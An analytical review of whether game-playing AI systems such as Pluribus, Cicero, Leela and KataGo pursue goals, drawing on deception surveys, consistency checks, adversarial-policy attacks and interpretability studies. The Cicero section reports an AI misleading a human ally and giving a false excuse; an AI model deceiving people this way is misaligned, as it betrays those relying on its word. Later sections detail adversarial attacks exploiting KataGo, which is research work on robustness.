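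Libratus's play is therefore easier to predict if we assume it is trying to play in a way that no opponent can beat. If we assumed it was trying to take as much money as possible from its current opponent, we would wrongly expect it to bluff timid players more. As with AlphaGo's narrow wins, "trying to win" leaves out a detail we need to predict the moves.

With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so what a program should aim for is less clear. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose places on a ring, each wanting to be far from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if the players each pick a place from a different arrangement, they can end up close together. The researchers instead set out to build a program that consistently beat professionals. The program still computed its strategy by reducing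 regret in games against copies of itself.

### Does a bluff count as deception?

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) includes Pluribus in its survey of systems that have learned to deceive. It defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve something other than saying what is true. Its evidence for Pluribus is a video of a hand in which the program made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. (The paper describes the game as two-player poker, but it was the six-player game.)

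This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. Park and colleagues argue that, for managing risk, it matters more whether a system regularly behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a human. In their 2024 published version, they acknowledge that "systematic" is subjective and say they use the definition as a guide rather than a strict standard. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, also counts bluffing in Texas hold'em as deception.

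Many people would say that to deceive someone, you must aim to make them believe something false. Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, which draws on an interview with Noam Brown, describes Pluribus's bluffs as a way to get opponents to fold rather than as lies.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formal version of the stricter view. One player deceives another about a statement if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the statement, and the first doesn't believe it. The test for intention uses only behaviour. Roughly, a player intends an outcome if they would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

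A bluff in the small game seems to pass the test for intention, because a bettor with a losing card could just as well check if the caller were certain to give up the pot either way. By this standard even a table of probabilities can "intend" the caller to fold, so the standard is much weaker than it sounds. The bettor's information also includes that the card is a loser, so the bettor doesn't believe "I have a winner".

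The requirement of a false belief is harder to satisfy. A caller who knows the equilibrium strategy will correctly believe that a bet has a two-thirds chance of coming from a winning card. When the bettor is bluffing, the bet misleads the caller a little, by raising the caller's estimate of that chance from one half to two thirds. But when the card is a winner, the same increase brings the caller closer to the truth, and a check reveals that the card is a loser. Averaged over all hands, the caller knows more after the bettor acts than before, and the bettor profits by limiting how much the caller learns.

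This is a difficulty for Park and colleagues too, because their definition also requires false beliefs. They could reply that the professionals didn't know Pluribus's bluffing frequencies and may have been badly wrong about its cards. That is quite possible, but Pluribus's method doesn't depend on such mistakes and would produce the same bluffs against opponents who had read its whole strategy.

Pluribus does calculate something close to an opponent's beliefs. For each hand it might hold, it tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current situation, then works out how to play all of those hands before acting with its actual one. An opponent who knew its strategy would correctly infer these probabilities. Pluribus uses them to keep its play balanced across its possible hands, and the calculation assigns no value to an opponent's mistaken belief.

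A program could be built to aim at giving its opponent false beliefs. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates a bargaining game in which the receiver tries to infer from a sender's offers whether the sender is strategic or makes offers at random. The sender uses a model of the receiver's reasoning to find offers that will make the sender look random, and makes those. The receiver then stops holding out for better offers by rejecting low ones. The receiver's mistake is a step in the sender's calculation, and the sender could not choose offers this way without its model of the receiver.

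*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* draws the same distinction, between deception that a system learns by trial and error and deception that targets another player's inferences. Pluribus's bluffs are much closer to the first kind. If "deception" covers both kinds, then Pluribus deceives, but that doesn't establish whether it represents a goal of fooling anyone. The published algorithm shows that it does not.

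### Cicero

In Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, players negotiate in private before writing down their moves, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. A good player has to predict what the others will do and persuade them to cooperate. Meta's program Cicero exchanged written messages with human players and played very well against them.

A message such as "I will support your move" asserts something, which a poker bet doesn't, so it is easier to say when Cicero has told a falsehood. Its makers tried to prevent falsehoods by training it on a selection of truthful messages and designing its messages to match the moves it expected to make. They described it as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them said it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

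Park and colleagues disagree, based on records of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England. It then offered to support England's move into Belgium, and told Germany once England had accepted. At the end of the turn, it attacked England in Belgium. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats this claim.

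The messages show that Cicero misled England, and they are better evidence of planning than anything in Pluribus's games. But they don't quite establish that Cicero planned to mislead. A program that recalculates its moves as the conversation develops could plan to attack England when it writes to Germany, plan to help England when it writes to England, and switch back to attacking before the turn ends. Each message would then match the program's plan when it was sent. To rule this out, someone would have to check which moves Cicero was planning when it wrote to England.

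Another of Cicero's messages was unrelated to any planned move. After Cicero's servers had been down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues explain this reply by saying that Cicero had the goal of winning by building trust. They argue, much as Dennett would, that the usefulness of such explanations is evidence that AI systems really have goals. A simpler explanation here is that Cicero learned to write from messages between human players, who often give such excuses after disappearing from an online game for ten minutes.

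## Controlled tests: inconsistent evaluations and adversarial opponents

Games between strong players reach only a small fraction of the positions that the rules of chess and Go allow. Researchers have tested engines on other positions by giving them pairs that must have the same value, and by training opponents to beat one particular program. Engines fail both kinds of test in ways that a beginner could notice.

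People read these failures in two ways. On the misjudgement reading, the engine is trying to win but misjudges the position. On the patchwork reading, nothing in the engine pursues winning as such, and it only has many judgements that fit the games it trained on. Both readings predict similar play in familiar positions, so unfamiliar positions are more useful for telling them apart.

### Consistency checks on Leela

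Nobody plays chess well enough to say whether Leela's estimate of +0.3 for a complicated position is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing estimates that should be equal. If two of them differ, at least one is wrong, even if no human can tell which.

They tested four rules. If a player has only one legal move, the estimate should be the same before and after it. The estimate should also stay the same after Leela's recommended move, since the estimate is supposed to assume best play. Swapping the two sides, so that White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, should leave the player to move with the same prospects. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the estimate, because only pawn moves and castling depend on direction.

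Leela searched 400 positions for each estimate, which is enough for superhuman play. Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random pawnless positions for the rotated and reflected boards, and recorded the largest difference in Leela's estimates among several versions of each position. They tested each of the other rules on 400,000 positions from a database of games. The table gives the share of samples in which Leela's estimates, on its scale from −1 to +1, differed by more than a given amount.

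| Rule | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is the gap between an even position and one where the player expects 75% of the available points. About 180 of the generated boards had a larger difference. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, and taking the largest of several differences also raises the rate, so the 6.1% is higher than the rate in normal play.

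Some of the failures would lose a game, though. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because White could now force mate.

More search reduces the number of failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, depending on the size of the difference between evaluations. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

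Fluri and colleagues found more failures when they searched for them deliberately. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the best results, to find boards with large differences in evaluation. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of random boards. In three runs of the genetic algorithm, the rates were 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.5%.

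Stockfish also broke all four rules, both with its neural network and with the old handcrafted evaluation. People wrote the handcrafted version, which suggests that such errors don't come entirely from learning from a limited set of games.

Leela values a win the same on both versions of a rotated board. Its estimates disagree only about how likely a win is, so these results don't show that it lacks a coherent goal. A person can want money and still get two different totals when counting it. Leela's policy output can also disagree with its own value estimate, which is a different kind of inconsistency. The rates of inconsistency are low enough that assuming "Leela is trying to win" still predicts its moves very well in ordinary positions, and both readings allow for occasional errors that become more common on strange boards. To separate them, we need failures that are large, systematic and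 easy to repeat.

### Training an opponent to beat only KataGo

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat a particular opponent by provoking its mistakes, without playing well in general. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two such policies against KataGo.

Each adversary began as a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own side of the games. It used a tree search like KataGo's, but took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network instead of its own, so it could find bad moves that KataGo would answer with even worse ones. The strongest odds-chess programs similarly search with a model of a fallible opponent.

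An adversary that started out playing randomly would never beat a strong version of KataGo, so it would have little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against weaker versions from early in KataGo's training, then moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters, and the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

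### The passing trick

A game of Go ends after two passes in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them if play went on, and remove them before counting. Computers usually play under rules that avoid this negotiation, such as the Tromp-Taylor rules. These give a player one point for each of their stones on the board and for each intersection in an empty region that touches only their stones.

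Suppose the adversary holds a corner worth 100 points and KataGo controls the other 261. KataGo's area contains 60 of its own stones, 20 stray adversary stones and 181 empty points. Humans would remove the stray stones and give KataGo the win by 261 to 100. Under the computer rules, the stray stones stay, and the 181 empty points count for nobody because they touch both colours. KataGo gets 60 points for its stones, and the adversary gets 120 for its corner and the stray stones. KataGo can avoid this by playing on and capturing the stray stones, which doesn't lower its score under these rules. If it passes before doing so, the adversary passes as well and wins.

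The first adversary learned to create such positions. It beat KataGo's strongest network of the time in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, which made KataGo about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move in each game, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted, on average, a win by 134.5 points, but one move later it lost by an average of 86 points.

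A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* objected that KataGo plays by the rules humans use and would have won under them, so the attack only abuses a technicality. The commenter later called the matter less clear-cut. Wang replied that the attack does win on a technicality, but that KataGo's training had covered it. KataGo trained under many rule sets, with the rules given to the network as an input. The rule set used in these games was the most common in training, though it made up only between a few percent and 20% of the data. KataGo also has an optional setting that makes it pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched it off.

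A little search is enough to stop this attack. When KataGo searched eight positions a move, the adversary won 15% of games, or 88% if it modelled KataGo's search in addition to its network. When KataGo searched 32 positions, the adversary could not win at all.

A little search is enough to stop KataGo from passing, because it only has to try the adversary's pass in reply once. Suppose the network rates KataGo's position after a pass at +0.99. When the search tries the adversary's pass, the game ends, so the program applies the scoring rules and records −1. That single visit lowers the average for passing from 0.99 to about zero, while capturing a stray stone still scores about 0.99.

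### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule that prevented it from passing until passing was safe. The first adversary lost every game against this version. They repeated the training from scratch and got a second adversary that wins quite differently.

In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The second adversary begins with poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning soon rises above 90%. The adversary then places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 with moves that even a person with a few months' experience might find, but it didn't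 play them, and the adversary captured the whole ring.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Special passing rule | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it searches more than 128 positions a move. Searching ten million takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. They also tested KataGo on five positions, each its last chance to win in a game it had lost while searching a million positions a move. Even when it searched a billion positions, it chose a losing move in all five. The adversary in these games had learned to set traps that take longer to close than those of an earlier, weaker version. Against that version, searching 500,000 positions had been enough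 for KataGo to find a winning move in eight cases out of ten.

The adversary plays at a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it easily, and on a public server it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. The server test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a human's. So the adversary beats KataGo, which beats every human, but almost any human amateur beats the adversary.

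People can also carry out the attack. Another of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

To find out what KataGo was getting wrong, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones. In each pair, one board contained a complete ring and the other a ring with a gap. The best moves and the safety of every group were the same on both boards, and the scores were within a point of each other. KataGo's estimates for the two boards differed dramatically, even though completing the ring had almost no bearing on who was winning.

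David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested to the researchers that programs like it evaluate such groups poorly, which are normally very rare. Wu has also proposed that the network evaluates a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. This method could work on ordinary branching groups but fail on a ring, for example if a count of the group's escape routes travelled around the ring and the network added it twice.

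### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness by training new adversaries against each.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a player was carrying out the cyclic attack. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary further against the December 2023 network, the adversary won 65% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. Wu then added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary, which used a larger ring of stones, beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move.

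They also found a "gift" attack, which involves no ring. KataGo offers the adversary two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the game so that the recapture would do so. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo searching 512 positions a move, but it worked less well against deeper search.

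KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids, so it had the relevant information. Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from normal games, where the same shape comes up fairly often and is harmless, and the exact form of the rule almost never matters.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it trained against, though seldom in every game. The last adversary, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the final KataGo, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. A separate adversary, trained with under 5% as much computation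 as KataGo, won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions a move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Both adversaries used rings, and to a human the rings from different rounds look much alike and are about equally easy to handle.

For the third, they changed the type of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so each layer combined information from nearby points on the board. Each layer of a transformer can combine information from the whole board, so if Wu's explanation was right, a transformer might not have the problem. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it could win two games out of three against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, on the project's website, it is just short of superhuman. A retrained adversary won 78% of games against it when the transformer searched 65,536 positions a move. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won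 2.5% of games when the transformer searched 512.

Because the network type can't be the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An engine that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses, so if it can't attack a ring, it gets no practice defending one. Wu's explanation of why the repairs don't generalize is consistent with this. Rings vary in size, how much empty space they enclose, whether the stones inside are safe, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary self-play covers the equivalent variety in ordinary fights but very little of it for rings, and a new adversary needs to find only one combination that the training missed.

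AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has released transformer networks since these tests and that they misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the new design alone removes the cyclic weakness. It is an open question whether a newly trained adversary could beat the 2026 networks.

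In July 2026, KataGo lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with a two-stone advantage, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026)). In the deciding game, KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin avoided fights, built solid territory and won by 11.5 points. He won the match by playing well from a favourable start, rather than in the way described above, so the result has no bearing on the two readings.

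### Whether losing like this counts against having a goal

A chess master who falls into a trap was still trying to win, so a loss alone isn't evidence that a player lacks that goal. A loss would be evidence if the player had information that a move loses and made it anyway, or if better information didn't change its choices.

In the cyclic games, KataGo's moves are consistent with its estimates. Its value network typically gives it more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. A player who was that far ahead and thought the ring was safe could reasonably ignore the stones gathering around it. In many of the lost positions, when a deeper search finds the danger, KataGo also changes its move. The misjudgement reading predicts both the consistency and the change of move.

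The failed defences are better evidence for the patchwork reading. A human who learns that rings can be captured will watch out for rings of every shape, whereas KataGo trained on many ring positions and learned to handle those but not similar ones. But this is evidence about how the network judges whether a group is safe. It doesn't settle what the engine uses that judgement for, since a player could be very bad at learning about rings and still want to win.

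The losses do limit what we can claim about KataGo's behaviour. MEG, which measures how well a goal predicts a player's choices, depends on the results against a given opponent. When it searches 4,096 positions a move, KataGo wins about 4% of its games against the cyclic adversary, hardly better than random play, so its score for winning would be close to zero. A human novice would score much higher against the same opponent. KataGo is goal-directed within the game against almost every opponent, but that description stops being useful at the moves that decide its games against this one.

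MIRI argued that nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish stop playing to win. The passing adversary makes KataGo, when run without search, stop playing in a position it could easily have won by continuing. MIRI could fairly reply that KataGo without search is not what people mean by a superhuman engine, but the cyclic attack works on KataGo with search.

Passing too early is still the hardest case for the misjudgement reading. With a ring, KataGo mispredicts what will happen later in the game. When it passes too early, the board is almost final and only the winner under the rules in force remains to be decided. One could say that the network is trying to win under those rules and has miscounted, or equally that it is pursuing a lead as humans would count it and has counted correctly. Its predicted win by 134.5 points looks like the human count.

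The network's training makes the patchwork reading more plausible here. In self-play, a player with this much territory presumably almost always won under whichever scoring rules applied, so the network could learn to predict results well without checking for stray stones. Wang and colleagues also attribute the error to positions very unlike those in self-play.

The search doesn't have this problem because it scores finished games by the actual rules. The misjudgement reading therefore fits KataGo with search, which has an exact standard of winning and follows it whenever the search can reach the end of the game. The passing trick makes it doubtful whether the network alone has any such standard.

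Varying the rules could reduce the doubt. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, so a researcher could test it on many boards with stray stones, each under rules that make passing safe and again under rules that make it lose. If the network passed only when passing was safe, except in a few unusual shapes, it would be tracking what counts as a win, but if it passed under both sets of rules, it would be repeating a pattern from its training games. Wu ran a small version of this test on the gift attack, and the outputs stayed the same when the rules changed, which favours the patchwork reading for that position.

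An informative experiment on rings would change the network's judgement directly. Wang and colleagues found that complete and broken rings produce clearly different activity in a few parts of one late layer, and that training against the attack changes the same parts. Suppose a researcher altered that activity so that the network treated an unfamiliar ring as in danger. If the misjudgement reading is right, the estimated chance of winning should fall, and the policy should start defending the ring but stop when another move is worth more than the ring. If the estimate fell but the policy kept playing elsewhere, the network would have separate habits for judging positions and choosing moves, with no shared aim.

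## Inside chess and Go networks: look-ahead and what overrides it

A neural network chooses a move through a series of layers, each of which produces many numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers and change them partway through the computation, so they can look for a represented goal without inferring it from moves. Most of this work is on networks playing without tree search. Erik Jenner, who led one of the main studies, says in AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) that neural networks now play chess well even with only one run per move, and asks what happens inside them during that run.

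Several of the studies examine the same Leela network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It stores a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates all the lists, partly by copying information from one square to another. At the end, the network scores a move, such as a rook going from d4 to h4, using only the lists for the move's starting and ending squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network has stored on a particular square.

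### Reading a network with probes

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Such a probe can calculate very little by itself, so if it can detect whether Black threatens checkmate, the network must have already done most of the calculation.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes like this on AlphaZero's chess network, using positions from human games. One probe predicted the overall score that Stockfish 8, an old version with a handcrafted evaluation, gave each position. On their accuracy scale, 0 is no better than always guessing the average score and 1 is perfect. The probe's accuracy was very low early in AlphaZero's training and later rose above 0.75, although AlphaZero was not trained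 on Stockfish's scores.

Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only the tree search, looks at least one move ahead.

Among the positions where the probes' predicted score was furthest from Stockfish's, twelve predictions were too favourable to White, and in all twelve positions White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the moves that follow. The search a network works with therefore partly determines what it learns to represent.

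Some human concepts are easier to read from a chess network's early layers than from its later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that probes for threats and material imbalance worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

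A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activations, but the network may never use it. The probe may also have detected something that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe their own evidence as correlational.

### Future moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching to test what information the network uses. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then mates with a rook on h4. Suppose a researcher makes a second version of the board with a small change that spoils the combination, such as an extra black piece that can block the rook. The researcher runs the network on both boards, then runs it on the original again, but partway through replaces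 the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the spoiled board. If the network now gives the knight move a much lower probability, it was using the information stored on that square.

Many puzzles have solutions that a player could guess from the look of the position. To avoid these, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept only the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. They also chose the small changes to the board so that they greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's.

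If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter in the example, because White's rook will land there on the third move, counting both players' moves. It did, and so did the corresponding square in the other puzzles. Patching this square about two thirds of the way through the network lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), so this is enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%.) As expected, the altered square and the square where the first move lands also had large effects. When Jenner and colleagues patched the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, the log odds fell by 0.55 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 37%.

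Jenner and colleagues then looked at how the information travels. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information between squares. Each head has a weight for every pair of squares. One of Leela's 360 heads often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, where the network uses it to score the first move. The researchers set the weight for that pair of squares to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

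Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. There are 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook there would attack. Blocking this information lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

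Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random parameters, so the probe alone does not explain the 92% accuracy.

These results establish that Leela's network represents some future moves and uses them to choose the present one. How often it does so is less clear, because the puzzles used make up only 2.5% of the original collection. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the full collection, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually because Black captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the puzzles used. In a forum post also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much less common in random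 positions.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Probes identified the seventh move's landing square more often than probes on an untrained network did, but their accuracy was low. Patching the fifth move's square had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

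The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also seems to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. It responds to certain patterns of landing squares wherever they occur in the sequence, which suggests something more general than a separate memory for each combination. But it matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and when the line ends in checkmate. Another head is more active when there is no mate, and in some types of puzzle no single head matters much.

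Cruz also collected 609 positions with two lines of about equal strength, where Leela gave the first move of each a probability of around one half. Patching the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line. For example, if one line depends on a rook reaching h4, disturbing the information on h4 tends to raise the probability of the other. This suggests that the network compares the consequences of both lines, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one solution. Cruz says the experiments can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

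### What counts as search

Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead but avoid claiming that it searches. They define look-ahead as representing future moves along a line of play and using them to choose a move. Search also requires comparing several lines. A network might look ahead without searching if it examined one promising line and, when that line failed, fell back on a safe-looking move without examining other lines. By this definition, Cruz's result is some evidence of search.

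A critic who replied to the forum post sets a higher standard, defining look-ahead as a general procedure: take a likely move, work out the resulting position, judge it, and repeat. A network could instead learn patterns that span several moves. It might learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when the black king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it might learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back and block the rook. This network would also store crucial information on h4, so patching h4 would have the same effect. But only a network that works through the moves could detect a blocking piece it had never encountered in this pattern.

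Jenner agrees that Leela probably doesn't use a fully general procedure, but sees no sharp boundary between specific patterns and a general procedure. A pattern might apply only to a rook on h4 or, with increasing generality, to any rook on the h-file, any rook mate, or any threat that a piece can block. Jenner puts Leela somewhere in the middle of this range.

The critic then tested the network on composed chess problems, which often have unusual positions and surprising solutions. Leela's policy output ranked the right first move highest in slightly over half of 1,895 problems that had only one winning move. If the network had found these moves by working out the mate, the critic reasoned, its value output should have given a high chance of winning. But when it chose correctly in a mating problem, it gave White an average winning chance of only about 40%, compared with about 30% when it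 chose wrongly. The estimate didn't depend on how many moves the mate took. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, although longer mates are normally harder for a player who calculates.

A co-author of the paper replied that many of the problems were probably too hard for Leela, which got the first move right because the move looked natural. The paper's filter was meant to remove puzzles that a network could solve this way. The critic had considered using a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected puzzles transformers were bad at.

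The composed problems are good evidence that Leela often finds a winning move without recognising that it wins, but weaker evidence that it doesn't look ahead. The test assumes that anything the network computes about future moves will reach its value output, but later work on the policy showed that information in the middle layers can have little influence on an output. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. The critic accepts that Leela might combine a lot of pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, and the paper's author thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

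### How a Go network reads ladders

The ladder in Go is a simpler case, because its outcome can depend on a single distant stone. The attacker chases a group diagonally across the board, and each move forces the defender to extend the group. At the edge, the group runs out of room and the attacker captures it. But if the defender has a stone in the ladder's path, the group can connect to it and escape. Human beginners learn this quickly, but many Go programs have needed a separate routine to work out ladders.

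Leela Zero, an open-source copy of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, has no such routine, so its network has to judge ladders by itself. In 2023, a researcher tested it on 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a stone blocked the path. The network gave the move that continues the attack an average probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked.

Patching showed that a small part of the network carries most of this information. Each of the network's 40 layers has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researcher ran the network on a board with a clear path and replaced one channel in the first five layers with its values from the blocked board. This changed the move's log probability by 79.9% as much as a real blocking stone does. The next most important channel produced only 15.7% of that change. Information in this network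 can spread by at most two points per layer, so the network seems to detect the blocking stone almost as soon as information about it can reach the ladder.

This channel does not detect ladders as such. When the researcher moved a stone to remove the ladder, the channel hardly changed, even though the move probabilities changed completely. The channel serves only one of the four diagonal directions, and similar channels appear to serve the others. The network's evaluation of the position was also much less accurate when the ladder had already run for an unusual number of moves. So Leela Zero seems to rely on a set of shortcuts, each tied to one direction and to the ladder lengths common in training, much as the critic suspects Leela does in chess. Such a shortcut can predict what will happen without representing each move in between.

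### Correct moves that the last layers discard

The network's final choice may not follow its look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found this by examining the moves Leela's network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They adapted the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations after a given layer, skips the later layers' contributions, and feeds the result into the part of the network that scores moves. This gives a probability for every move after each layer.

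They entered the early-stopped versions in a tournament against each other.

| Layers completed | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| 6 | 993 |
| 11 | 1082 |
| 13 | 1356 |
| 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

The network gains almost 600 points in its last layer, but in some puzzles the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could finish these combinations even though it did not start them.

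Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and 76.9% of the correct moves give check. The network plays a quiet move instead 68.3% of the time. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The network usually switches away from the correct move very late, since 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved just before the last step of the last layer.

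Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the middle layers had found the correct moves by luck. They found that look-ahead was present and favoured the correct move, but something else outweighed it. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the same attention head carried information back from it. In one puzzle, setting a single weight in that head to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

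Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They took four measures from Stockfish's old evaluation, including the safety of the player's own king and the opponent's threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would change each measure. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers gave more weight to defence.

They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations as it runs. The most effective version, applied just before the layer where most of the solutions disappear, weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, and its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92%.

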